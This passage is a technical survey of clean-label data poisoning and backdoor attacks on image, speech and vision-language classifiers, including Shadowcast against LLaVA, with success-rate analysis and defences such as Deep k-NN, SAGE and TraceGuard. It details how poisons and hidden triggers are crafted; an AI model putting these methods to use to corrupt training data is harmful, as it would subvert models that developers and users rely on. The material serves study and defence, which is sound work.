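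With a frozen extractor, using five views of the target instead of one raised success on unseen angles by more than 16 percentage points, to just under 50%, without adding poisons. The gain was 12 points when all layers could change. The test varied only the angle and used pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so it is unclear how well the method would work with new lighting, distances or backgrounds.

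### Hidden-trigger backdoors

A backdoor has to work for a whole class of images that carry the trigger, not just one object. In BadNets, an early attack, the attacker pastes a small patch onto training images and mislabels them, so an inspector can see both the patch and the wrong label. Saha and colleagues hide both with a feature collision.

One of their pairs is warplanes and French bulldogs. The attacker perturbs photographs of bulldogs until their features resemble those of warplanes with the patch, and labels the photographs correctly as bulldogs. The patch never appears in the training set. After training, the model tends to classify a new warplane picture as a bulldog if the attacker adds the patch. Unlike the poisoner in the frog and aeroplane example, this attacker must be able to alter the input when the model is in use.

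The collision has to work for warplane images and patch positions that the attacker has never tried, so at every step the algorithm draws a new batch of warplane images and pastes the patch at random positions. It then pairs each poison with a different patched image that is nearby in feature space, and moves the poison's features toward that image's features. The one-to-one pairing keeps the poisons from clustering around a few patched images.

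Saha and colleagues tested this with AlexNet on ten random pairs of ImageNet classes. They added 100 poisons to 800 clean images from the poisons' class and retrained only the final layer to tell the two classes apart. The patch covered less than 2% of the image. Accuracy on patched images fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 98.2%, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal the attack. With the same number of poisons, BadNets reduced accuracy on patched images to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective.

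This result is weaker than it may look, because random guessing between two classes gives 50% accuracy and the poisons made up a ninth of their class. With 1,000 classes, 400 poisons made the model assign 36% of patched images to the attacker's chosen class, and 1,000 poisons raised this to 63%. Retraining more layers weakened the attack, as it does with ordinary collisions. In a version that used features from an earlier layer, accuracy on patched images was 50% when only the final layer was retrained and 65% when the last three were.

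### From images to speech

*DRL-CLBA* (2026) applies the same idea to classifiers that recognise spoken commands, speakers or emotions. A neural network first hides a trigger sound in recordings of one class, slightly differently each time. The attacker then perturbs recordings of another class, without changing their labels, until their features match those of the triggered recordings.

The main novelty of DRL-CLBA is that it finds the perturbation with a second network, trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. The image attacks instead follow the gradient of the feature distance, which requires full access to the surrogate. The second network takes as input the features of the current recording and of the recording it should match, and outputs a change. The reward rises as the features get closer, falls as the recording departs from the original, and includes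 a bonus if the surrogate still classifies the recording correctly. Without the bonus, the success rate on one model dropped from 88% to 75%.

With a poisoning rate of 0.8%, the attack succeeded on 86 to 91% of triggered recordings in a test with 35 spoken commands, depending on the model. On one of the emotion datasets, the success rate was 72 to 86%. When the attacker computed the poisons on one model and the victim used a different design, ResNet-50, the success rate on the spoken commands was 77 to 84%, compared with 88 to 91% on the known model. This drop is much smaller than in the image experiments, but under this threat model the attacker can also influence the training process, which someone who only uploads recordings could not do.

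It is also uncertain how much reinforcement learning contributes. The two best competing gradient-based methods use different triggers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the search method. On one model, DRL-CLBA led after 100 steps with 83% against 78% and 76%, but after 40 steps one of the competing methods was ahead by almost 10 points. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) notes that research on audio poisoning is still sparse and has no standard benchmarks, so independent comparisons are hard to find.

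## Measuring how often collision poisoning succeeds

An attack's success rate is the share of trials in which the poisoned model gives the target the label the attacker wanted. Published rates for feature collision run from 0 to 100%, and much of that spread comes from the test conditions. Shafahi and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues used different networks, different limits on the perturbation and different amounts of training data, so comparing their success rates doesn't show which attack is stronger. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore reran the main attacks in a common framework and measured how much each condition affects the success rate.

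### How the comparison works

They first reproduced each attack roughly as its inventors had tested it. For feature collision, they computed 50 poisons on the small AlexNet, with a faint overlay of the target in each, and then trained the same network for 20 more passes on the CIFAR-10 images it had already seen. They then changed one condition at a time. Most figures are averages over 100 trials. For each trial, they randomly chose the target, the poisons' class, the base images and one of ten trained copies of the network.

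The earlier papers had used fewer trials and fixed pairs of classes. With 100 trials, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points, compared with 18 for the 30 trials that Shafahi and colleagues ran. The choice of classes also affects the success rate. The reproduced attack succeeded in 92% of trials with random pairs, but in 80% when the targets were aeroplanes and the poisons were frogs. Shafahi and colleagues had measured 53% on that pair. Chance doesn't easily explain a gap that large, so some difference between the reproduction and the original probably affected the result. One known difference is that the victim trained for 20 passes in the reproduction and 10 in the original.

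### What lowers the 92%

| Change from the baseline | Success of feature collision |
|---|---|
| none | 92% |
| victim trained with SGD and data augmentation | 51% |
| extractor trained on separate data (CIFAR-100) | 16% |
| change to each pixel capped at 8/255 | 7% |
| target image mirrored | 7% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% |

SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the standard way to train such networks, while the original papers used a variant called Adam. Data augmentation, in which the developer randomly crops and mirrors the training images, is also routine, so 51% is a fairer starting point than 92%.

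The cap probably hurts so much because it leaves little room for the overlay, which the attack needs when all layers can change.

Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target to imitate a new photograph of the same object. They regard the 7% success rate as an upper bound, since a real change of scene alters the picture more than mirroring does. This bound is doubtful for other networks, because they trained this AlexNet without mirrored images, which did little to make the features of an image and its mirror image similar.

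The row for separate training data is weak evidence that separate data protects a model. The original feature-collision test used an extractor already trained on the fine-tuning images, which is not how transfer learning normally works. Replacing it with one trained on CIFAR-100 seems to cut success from 92% to 16%, but this also changed the architecture to ResNet-18, on which the attack's success had already dropped to 4%. The convex polytope attack used ResNet-18 from the start, and its success rose from 88% to 100% with separate data.

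The paper gives two different success rates for the convex polytope attack under SGD and augmentation, 19.09% in the text and 12% in the appendix. The 19.09% figure can't come from 100 trials, which would produce a whole percentage. The attack loses most of its effect by either figure.

### The benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues fixed one set of conditions so that later attacks could be compared. Every attack gets the same randomly chosen targets and base images, and no pixel may change by more than 8/255. In the transfer-learning test, the attacker has a ResNet-18 extractor trained on CIFAR-100. The victim freezes an extractor and trains a final layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, including 25 poisons. The victim uses the attacker's extractor in the white-box version and a VGG11 or MobileNetV2 extractor in the black-box version. In the from-scratch test, the victim trains a network from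 random weights on 50,000 images, including 500 poisons. A second set of tests uses TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, with 250 poisons.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 white-box | CIFAR-10 black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet white-box | TinyImageNet black-box | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
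| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.67% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |

Bullseye Polytope is clearly the strongest attack on a known, frozen extractor, and none of the attacks does well on an unknown one. The appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 transfer figures for feature collision (16% and 3.5%) and convex polytope (24% and 4.5%), but the attacks rank in the same order. When models are trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope's lead over gradient matching could be chance, because each figure is based on only 25 trials.

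Feature collision's 1.33% success rate when training from scratch means 4 successes in 300 runs. These are hard to tell apart from ordinary mistakes, because even without poisons, a classifier with 94% accuracy puts a random test image into any particular wrong class about 0.7% of the time (6% divided by nine wrong classes).

Small samples also limit newer results. Han and colleagues found that feature collision's success rate rose from 15% to 35% as the perturbation cap increased from 8/255 to 22/255. With 20 trials per setting, that is 3 successes against 7, too few to establish that the larger cap helped.

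### How many poisons are realistic

Feature collision's success rate in the white-box test rises with the number of poisons, to 59% with 100 and 93% with 250. But each class has only 250 images in this test, and all the poisons come from one class, so an attacker using 250 poisons controls every training image of that class.

To estimate how many of a class's images an outsider could control, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class name and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 images (for frogs) and 14 (for dogs). The benchmark's 25 poisons are a tenth of their class, so an attacker would need to control about the same share of images as the largest source does.

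Papers usually state the number of poisons as a percentage of the training set, which makes different experiments look more alike than they are. When 1% of the data was poisoned, the convex polytope attack succeeded every time with 5 poisons among 500 images, but only 26% of the time with 500 among 50,000. Feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78% between the same two dataset sizes. Each attack ran in its own original setup, so these figures can't be used to rank the two methods, but they show that the percentage alone doesn't determine how hard the task is.

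### Attacks that follow the training process

When the victim trains from scratch, the attacker needs poisons that produce a particular result at the end of training. Huang and colleagues write this as two nested problems:

minimise L(T, wrong label; θ*) over the poisons, where θ* are the weights that training on the poisoned data produces

L is the loss, which is low when the model gives the target T the wrong label. Solving the problem exactly would mean retraining the model fully for every small change to the poisons and computing how each pixel affected the final weights, which is infeasible for deep networks. Feature collision avoids this by assuming that the features will not change during training.

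Huang and colleagues instead look only two training steps ahead in their method, MetaPoison. They take a partly trained network, train it for two steps on data that includes the poisons, and measure the loss on the target. They then trace the gradient back through both steps to the poisons' pixels and adjust those pixels. Poisons made with a single network worked only on that network at that point in its training, so they average over 24 networks at different stages and restart each one from new random weights once it has finished training. This forces the poisons to push the weights in the right direction at any stage, from any starting point.

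With 60 rounds of adjustment, each poison takes 2 × 2 × 60 × 24 = 5,760 forward and backward passes, compared with 12,000 for a collision on the small AlexNet. The 5,760 figure excludes training the 24 networks. Making 500 poisons took about 6 hours on one graphics processor.

MetaPoison was the first clean-label method to work on deep networks trained from scratch. It also worked on models trained by Google's Cloud AutoML service, whose design the researchers could not see. It is not in the benchmark table, and its perturbations would exceed the benchmark's cap because it shifts the image's colours as well as changing each pixel by up to 8 steps.

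Gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in *Witches' Brew* in 2020, avoids simulating the training steps. Let g_T be the gradient of the loss for the target with the wrong label, and g_P the gradient for the poisons with their correct labels. A training step of size α on the poisons changes the weights by −αg_P. To a first approximation, this changes the target's loss by:

−α g_T · g_P = −α ‖g_T‖ ‖g_P‖ cos φ

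where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, each step that helps the model learn the poisons also teaches it the wrong label for the target. The attacker therefore perturbs the poisons until the angle is as small as possible. The gradients cover the weights of every layer, so the attack can work even though the features change during training. Its weak point, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, explain, is that the gradients also change as the victim's weights do, and nothing guarantees that they stay aligned.

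The benchmark's 26% for gradient matching is an average of 45% on ResNet-18 (the design the attacker used), 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. Han and colleagues later measured higher rates on ResNet-18, with 75% at the same cap of 8/255, 95% at 16/255 and 100% at 22/255. Both teams followed nearly the same protocol, but the difference between 45% and 75% is unlikely to be chance, even with only 20 trials, so a single published rate for this attack is a rough guide at best.

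Gradient matching also takes longer to test. Xu and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10 took up to 1 hour 40 minutes, compared with 40 to 63 seconds for a plain collision on a frozen extractor. Much of the extra time may go to training the victim model, which any test of a from-scratch attack requires.

### Easy and hard targets

When a success rate is averaged over random targets, some of the target images may be almost always vulnerable and others almost never. Xu and colleagues used gradient matching on 100 aeroplane images, aiming for each of the nine wrong classes, and trained eight models for each of the 900 attacks. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked on all eight models and 17% worked on fewer than 40% of them.

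With a frozen feature extractor, feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of the images that clean models classified most consistently and 28.4% of those they classified least consistently. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% and 94.7%, respectively. Adding more poisons doesn't remove the difference between hard and easy images. Gradient matching needed to poison 5% of the training set to succeed on about 73% of attempts against the hardest images, but only 0.1% to succeed on 70% against the easiest.

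Xu and colleagues recommend judging attacks by how well they work on the hardest targets. This is the strictest test of a method, but a developer should worry more about the easiest targets, since an attacker who can choose any target will pick those.

The success count can also be inflated by cases where the clean model already gives the wrong answer that the attacker wanted. This happened in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class in the from-scratch tests, and the researchers removed these from their comparison of wrong classes. For the tests on a frozen extractor, they used only images that the clean models classified correctly at the end of training.

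### New photographs of the target

The benchmark tests the model on the exact image the attacker used to compute the poisons. An attacker who wants a system to misclassify a real car can't count on the system receiving that same image. When Chen and colleagues made poisons by gradient matching from one photograph of a car, the attack mostly worked only on photographs taken from similar angles.

They gave the attacker ten of the roughly 100 photographs of each car, taken from different angles, and tested on the rest. Correctly labelled images tend to have small gradients, and by the formula above, a small g_P has little effect on the target even when its direction is perfect. So they changed the loss, multiplying the cosine term by the squared distance between the two gradients, which also rewards the attacker for matching their length. Averaged over four network designs on CIFAR-10, success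 on unseen views rose from 64% to 83%. Without poisons, the models made the desired mistake about 1% of the time or less.

The CIFAR-10 tests allowed changes of 16/255, twice the benchmark's cap. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with a cap of 8/255, the success rate was 56%. The researchers also photographed five objects of their own in two scenes, varying the viewpoint, background and lighting. When the attacker had 20 photographs of each object, the success rate was 55%. On the full ImageNet dataset, they ran one trial with a car and one with an object of their own, and reached 99% and 100%, but two trials are little evidence of how often the attack would work.

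The attack also transfers to newer designs. Poisons computed on VGG11 succeeded 61% of the time on LeViT-384, which combines convolution with transformer attention layers, and 41% of the time on Swin V2, a larger transformer. Success also depends heavily on whether the attacker correctly guesses if the victim uses augmentation. On ResNet-18, it dropped from 90% to 34% when the attacker allowed for augmentation and the victim didn't use it.

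These experiments show that targeted poisoning can work on new photographs, but they use gradient matching, so they are not evidence that a plain collision would work on them too. The best evidence for collisions still comes from the multi-view version of Bullseye Polytope.

### Current pretrained encoders

Almost all of these success rates come from small networks and small images, not from the large pretrained encoders that many developers now freeze and build on.

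The closest test is on a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in text. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) attacked LLaVA-1.5 while its vision encoder stayed frozen and a developer fine-tuned the language part. In one task, the researchers perturbed pictures of a low-fuel warning light until their features resembled those of a check-engine light, and correctly captioned them as low-fuel lights. The fine-tuned model then tended to describe real check-engine lights as low-fuel lights. The attack took as few as 50 poisons, with perturbations capped at 8/255. The researchers tested it on 200 pictures per task that they had not used to make the poisons. The attack also worked when they computed the poisons on a different vision-language model.

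This test is more realistic than the benchmark in several ways, although the clean fine-tuning set had only 3,500 images, so 50 poisons were more than 1% of the data. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023. Comparable measurements of collision attacks are hard to find for ordinary classifiers on top of frozen encoders such as CLIP or DINOv2. The benchmark's 22% and 85% come from a small ResNet-18 and are not reliable estimates for these classifiers.

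### A checklist for reading a success rate

- What the attacker knew: the victim's exact weights, only its design, or neither.
- Which layers the victim trained, from what starting weights, and whether it used augmentation.
- Whether the extractor had already learned from the images used for fine-tuning.
- The largest change to any pixel, including any overlay of the target.
- The number of poisons, the size of the training set, and the share of their class that the poisons make up.
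- Whether the researchers drew targets and classes at random, and how much success varied between targets.
- Whether they tested on the same image they used to make the poisons or on new photographs.
- The number of trials, n. For a success rate p that is not close to 0 or 1, the margin of error is about 2√(p(1 − p)/n).
- How often a model trained without poisons makes the same mistake.

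## Finding and neutralising collided images in a training set

A developer who trains on images from the web can't spot collided images by eye, but in feature space, a frog image that has been moved toward aeroplanes is surrounded by aeroplane images while still labelled "frog". Many filters search for images whose labels differ from those of their neighbours in feature space. Other defences keep every image and change the training so that poisoned images do less harm.

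### Letting the neighbours vote

The simplest such filter is Deep k-NN, which Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, designed for feature collisions and convex polytope attacks. It has four steps:

1. Run every training image through the feature extractor and store its features.
2. For each image, find the k other images whose features are closest.
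3. Count the labels of those k neighbours.
4. Keep the image if its own label is the most common or ties for first place. Otherwise, drop it before training.

The filter fails if k is too small, because poisons around the same target vote for one another. Suppose ten poisons labelled "frog" surround an aeroplane, and each is closer to the other nine than to any clean image. For one of these poisons, the vote goes as follows:

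| k | Votes for "frog" | Votes for "aeroplane" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | kept |
| 15 | 9 | 6 | kept |
| 18 | 9 | 9 | kept (tie) |
| 19 | 9 | 10 | dropped |
| 50 | 9 | 41 | dropped |

With n poisons, k has to be at least 2n − 1. A developer doesn't know n, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the number of images in the largest class. If k is much larger, an image's neighbours include many from other classes, and the defence removes too many clean images. In their tests, accuracy dropped sharply once k exceeded four times the class size.

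With k equal to the class size, the filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. Against the convex polytope attack, it removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. No attack succeeded after filtering. However, Peri and colleagues tested only sets of poisons that had already succeeded against an undefended model, so these rates apply to successful collisions.

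No value of k helps if the poisons outnumber the clean images of the target's class. With 25 poisons and only 20 clean aeroplanes, each poison can have 24 other poisons among its nearest neighbours, but at most 20 aeroplanes. Peri and colleagues correct for small classes by copying their images until all classes are the same size. If the other classes have 50 images each, the 20 aeroplanes become 50 and outvote the 25 poisons.

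### More poisons and unfamiliar targets

*Bullseye Polytope* tests its attack, which centres the target among the poisons, against this filter. The fine-tuning set had 500 images, 50 per class, and the attacker did not know about the filter.

| k | Attack success with 5 poisons | Attack success with 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| no filter | 42.5% | 57.75% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 49.25% |
| 8 | 1.25% | 31.25% |
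| 10 | 0% | 26.5% |
| 18 | 0% | 3% |
| 22 | 0% | 0.25% |

Attack success approaches zero near the values of k that the formula predicts, which are 9 for five poisons and 19 for ten. At the larger values of k, the filter removed 26 to 31 images in total, including about 4% of the clean data.

The researchers also tested a centroid filter, which drops a fixed share of each class, starting with the images farthest from the class's average features. With five poisons, it had to drop 10% of the data to stop the attack. With ten, it had to drop 18% to reduce the attack's success rate to 3%. Nearly every image it dropped from the poisons' class was a poison, but the other nine classes lost the same share of their images, all of them clean. With 25 poisons, dropping 40% of the data reduced the success rate only from 75% to 70%. The poisons made up half of their class before filtering, so even a perfect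 ranking would have left five of them in place.

Centroid filtering did worse against plain collisions. Peri and colleagues set it to remove 1% of each class, which would have been exactly enough to remove all 800 poisoned images, but it found 395 of them.

Neighbour voting is less effective when the target belongs to none of the classes in the training set. For example, an attacker might want a model trained only on vehicles and animals to label a particular flower "ship". There is then no large group of correctly labelled flowers to outvote the poisons around it. In the Bullseye tests, k = 50 stopped attacks on ordinary targets, but attacks on flowers still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping the flower attacks required k above 150, three times the class size, and removed 45 clean images.

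### Which extractor to use for the vote

Which images count as neighbours depends on the feature extractor. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) compares extractors on a different problem, in which an attacker changes only labels, for example from "truck" to "deer". The poisoned model's own features worked poorly for detecting the changed labels. Using features from DINOv2, a public encoder trained without labels, raised the detection score by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Filtering the data and retraining stopped the truck attack and raised accuracy from 89.5% to 92.2%, close to the 92.6% of a model trained on clean labels.

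This advice doesn't carry over to collisions. An independent extractor helps catch wrong labels because it represents a truck labelled "deer" as a truck. A collided frog already has the right label. If the collision doesn't transfer to the independent extractor, the frog's neighbours there are frogs, and it passes the vote. The vote against collisions therefore has to use the extractor that the developer will train on. Running both votes should be more informative than running either alone, because an image that fails on the training extractor but passes on an independent one fits the pattern of a collision.

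### Training that weakens the poisons

Strong data augmentation is the change to training that takes the least extra work. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels, and cutout covers part of each image with a grey patch. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) explains why mixup should help against poisons that contain a faint overlay of the target. Such a poison is a blend of two images, so a model trained on many blends has already learned to handle it. This argument doesn't apply to collisions made without an overlay.

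Adversarial training makes the feature extractor less sensitive to the small pixel patterns that collisions depend on. In Peri and colleagues' tests, it stopped 98.6% of convex polytope attacks, but accuracy fell from 94% to 85%.

Geiping and colleagues reduced this drawback by training the model against poisons. Their method treats about three quarters of each batch as practice poisons and the rest as practice targets. It chooses a wrong label for the targets and perturbs the practice poisons with five steps of gradient matching, the attack that aligns training gradients. It then trains the model on the whole batch with the original labels. This repeatedly exposes the model to poisons while teaching it the correct labels for their targets.

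They compared defences against Bullseye Polytope on a ResNet-18 with a frozen extractor, using 500 poisons, a cap of 16/255 and 20 trials per defence:

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 92.0% |
| Deep k-NN | 75% | 91.9% |
| activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% |
| spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% |
| ordinary adversarial training, 8/255 | 5% | 77.8% |
| adversarial training on poisons | 10% | 88.6% |

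Activation clustering splits each class's images into two groups by their features and drops the smaller group. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and drops the images farthest along it. Both did better than adversarial training in Geiping and colleagues' tests, but the conditions favoured them, because hundreds of poisons around one target form a conspicuous group and the filters were given the exact number of poisons.

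Adversarial training on poisons doesn't need that number. It lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and took 40 minutes instead of 8. When only half of each batch was practice poisons, 70% of attacks still succeeded. The full version also worked when the model was trained from scratch, reducing the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 0% and that of MetaPoison from 70% to 10%. Where possible, the attackers in these tests computed their poisons on a model with the same defence, which makes the results more convincing than tests against an unprepared attacker.

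A robustly trained extractor provides some of the protection even when the developer fits the final layer in the ordinary way. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 20% of trials in this setting. A provider of pretrained models could therefore protect users who take no precautions themselves.

### Searching from a few confirmed poisons

SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in October 2026, starts from a small set of images that an expert has verified as either clean or poisoned. The standard set has 22 images: two poisons and two clean images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. For every other training image, SAGE computes a score:

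score = Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the image's features and those of the j-th verified image, and gⱼ is 1 if that verified image is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ controls how much the closest matches outweigh the others. SAGE drops the image if the score is at least 0.5.

Because there are ten times as many clean examples as poisons, SAGE drops an image only if it is clearly more similar to the poisons. If an image is equally similar to all the clean examples, and equally similar to both poisons, its score reaches 0.5 when its similarity to the poisons exceeds its similarity to the clean examples by ln(10)/τ. The paper's appendix gives τ as about 13 in one table and 3.5 in another for what seems to be the same extractor. The required difference is 0.18 with the first value and 0.65 with the second, so anyone reproducing SAGE needs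 to find out which is right.

Han and colleagues trained the extractor on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, so that images of the same class have similar features. This took half an hour, and screening 50,000 images took four minutes. They tested it with 500 poisons at three perturbation caps, given in steps out of 255. The counts are averages over 20 trials:

| Attack | Cap | Poisons SAGE found | Clean images SAGE removed | Poisons Deep k-NN found |
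|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8 | 490 | 506 | 34 |
| Feature collision | 16 | 497 | 272 | 85 |
| Feature collision | 22 | 496 | 335 | 115 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 8 | 500 | 347 | 65 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 16 | 496 | 336 | 176 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 22 | 500 | 358 | 219 |
| Gradient matching | 8 | 482 | 362 | 19 |
| Gradient matching | 16 | 480 | 417 | 39 |
| Gradient matching | 22 | 496 | 331 | 56 |

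SAGE found at least 96% of the poisons in every setting and removed 0.6 to 1.0% of the clean images. After filtering, feature collision and Bullseye Polytope never succeeded, and gradient matching succeeded in at most 5% of trials.

Deep k-NN found only 4 to 44% of the poisons, far below the 99% that Peri and colleagues measured, probably because these poisons were weaker collisions. They had no overlay, and Deep k-NN found more of them when a higher cap let their features move further. Bullseye poisons also don't need to be individually close to the target. The poisons can't have escaped by outvoting clean images, because Han and colleagues set k to the class size of 5,000, ten times the number of poisons.

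After Deep k-NN filtering, Bullseye Polytope at a cap of 16 succeeded in none of Han and colleagues' 20 trials, while Geiping and colleagues measured a 75% success rate in a similar test. Published results for this filter are therefore hard to rely on unless developers also test it on their own data.

The success rates for gradient matching need particular caution. Undefended models in that test were 95% accurate, but models trained after any of the five defences were only 88 to 91% accurate. Deep k-NN removed less than 0.5% of the data, which could hardly explain a five-point drop in accuracy. The defended models seem to have been trained differently, which may itself have weakened the attack. This problem doesn't affect the counts of poisons found.

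SAGE did less well outside these tests. On TinyImageNet, it found 126 of 250 Bullseye poisons and reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Against four clean-label backdoor attacks, 13 to 46% of triggered images still got the attacker's label. When the verified clean examples were not balanced across classes, SAGE needed about five confirmed poisons instead of two and removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

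The main practical difficulty is finding those first poisons, because professional inspectors miss most of them. An attacker could also make the poisons less alike, so that two confirmed examples reveal little about the rest. Han and colleagues discuss this weakness but do not test it.

### Poisons in captioned images

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, measured which signals separate poisoned image-caption pairs from clean ones, setting each threshold to flag 5% of the clean pairs. Neighbour density, which measures how close an example's nearest neighbours are, did poorly. A density measure combining images and text caught at most 7% of the poisons in any of five attacks. Image density alone caught 75% in one attack, MP-Nav, and 7% or less in the others. Low detection rates would be expected for collisions, because they move an image into a crowded region, where it doesn't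 look isolated.

Comparing a sample's neighbours by image with its neighbours by caption worked better. For example, a Shadowcast poison that shows a low-fuel light is near check-engine lights by image but near other low-fuel lights by caption. Measuring this disagreement caught 90% of Shadowcast poisons and 75% of MP-Nav poisons, but only 9 to 29% of the poisons in the other three attacks.

TraceGuard combines six measures and automatically determines how much data to remove. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed on average 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. It found every Shadowcast poison and cut that attack's success by 97 points, but the model's score on its normal task fell by 19 points. One attack through captions still succeeded 94% of the time after TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisons.

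It also removed 5 to 10% of the examples from sets without any poison, and 20% when the set came from mixed sources. In a test that varied the amount of poison for one attack, it missed the poisons at every rate below 5%. Attackers of web-scale data may poison a much smaller share. Han and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large dataset of captioned images, by buying expired web domains.

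### Certified defences and near-clones

A certified defence comes with a proof that no set of poisons up to a certain size can change a given prediction, however the attacker made them. Geiping and colleagues mention a method by Levine and Feizi that splits the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. If adding an image doesn't change the group of any other image, each poison can affect only one model. Suppose 200 models vote 160 to 40 for "aeroplane". Each poisoned model can switch its vote to the runner-up, which narrows the lead of 120 by two, so "aeroplane" still wins with any 59 poisons.

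The guarantee limits how much data each model can train on, since splitting 50,000 images into 200 groups leaves 250 per model. It also doesn't hold against 500 poisons, which could reach every group. If all the models use the same pretrained extractor, the proof doesn't cover poisons in the extractor's training data.

Theory also sets limits on some forms of detection. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) studies poisons that are near-clones, meaning that the model represents them almost as it represents the input they are meant to affect. The proof makes three assumptions. The model is kernel ridge regression, a mathematically simple stand-in for very wide networks. The poisons all lie at nearly the same point and share a wrong label. They also outweigh the clean data at the input under attack. For a common kernel, m poisons at distance r from that input then have these effects:

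change in output = y × exp(−r²/2ℓ²) × m / (nλ + m)

added curvature = (r²/ℓ⁴) × (change in output)²

Here y is the poisons' label as a number, n is the size of the training set, λ is the regularisation strength, and ℓ is the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. Some detectors look for unusually high curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the input changes. Moving the poisons from a distance of ℓ to a tenth of ℓ makes their effect 64% stronger but cuts the curvature by a factor of 37, so these detectors are less likely to find the stronger attack.

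The theory concerns wrongly labelled poisons, and its experiments use backdoor triggers. It may still apply to collisions on a frozen extractor, because the final layer receives an aeroplane's features with the label "frog", which is effectively wrong. The third assumption is doubtful, since clean aeroplanes often lie close to the target. The result also rules out only detection that relies on curvature. Neighbour voting relies on distance, and it most easily detects a near-clone surrounded by clean images of another class.

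Granziol also tested a penalty on how strongly the loss responds to changes in the input. With a trigger in 2% of the training images, raising the penalty reduced attack success from 82% to 7% and accuracy from 81% to 75%. Training five times as long recovered 4 points of accuracy but brought attack success back up to 71%.

### An order of checks

1. Even out the class sizes by copying images, then run the neighbour vote on the extractor that will be used for training, with k between one and two times the class size. This misses weak collisions, most gradient-matching poisons and many attacks on targets outside every class.
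2. Run activation clustering or spectral signatures on each class. They can find a large group of poisons that the vote misses, but their good results came with the exact number of poisons known in advance.
3. Repeat the vote with an independent encoder such as DINOv2. This finds wrong labels and passes most collisions that don't transfer to it. Images that failed the first vote and pass this one should go to an inspector first.
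4. If the inspector confirms at least two poisons, use them with a balanced set of clean images to run SAGE. It can miss poisons that don't resemble the confirmed ones, such as those of a second attacker.
5. For captioned data, compare each example's neighbours by image and by caption. This can miss attacks that poison a small share of the data, and it flags many clean examples, so a flag alone is not evidence of tampering.
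6. Train with strong augmentation, and add adversarial training on poisons if one wrong answer could do serious harm. In the tests on frozen extractors, up to 15% of targeted attacks still succeeded.

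## Choosing a target, or a method that needs none

An image's owner who wants to perturb it has to decide where to move its features. Feature collision moves them toward a chosen target. A related family of methods, feature dissimilarization, only moves them away from their original position, which seems to remove the need to choose a target. Zhang and colleagues conclude that dissimilarization can work without class labels and that collision can't. Many published methods don't fit this rule, because a method can need either a target or labels without needing the other.

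### The two objectives

Zhang and colleagues' 2026 review covers methods that make images "unlearnable", so that a model trained on them performs badly on clean images. Error-based methods raise or lower the training error of a surrogate model. Distribution-based methods compute no gradients and add a simple pattern that a model can link to a label. One-Pixel Shortcut, for example, changes a single pixel in each image. Representation-based methods change the features directly, either by collision or by dissimilarization. For images xᵢ with perturbations δᵢ, the two objectives are:

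collision: minimise Σᵢ Dist(Φ(xᵢ + δᵢ), Φ(T))

dissimilarization: maximise Σᵢ Dist(Φ(xᵢ + δᵢ), Φ(xᵢ))

Both objectives keep each perturbation within the same bound. The second contains only the image and the extractor, so an owner can compute it for an unlabelled image. The first also needs a target T. Zhang and colleagues argue that choosing T means choosing a target class or domain, so the owner needs at least a rough idea of the image's own category, though not an exact label. An owner who doesn't know that a photograph shows a dog might pick another dog as the target, and the collision would then achieve little.

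This argument is based on the form of the objectives rather than a comparison of results. Zhang and colleagues tested five error-based methods and two distribution-based ones (one for images and one for text), but no representation-based ones.

### Noise based on training error

Most papers on unlearnable images compare their results with error-minimising or error-maximising noise. To make error-minimising noise, the owner alternates between training a surrogate and adjusting the perturbations, and both steps lower the surrogate's error on the correct labels. The noise becomes an easy clue to the label, so a developer's model learns to recognise the noise and tends to learn little about what the pictures show.

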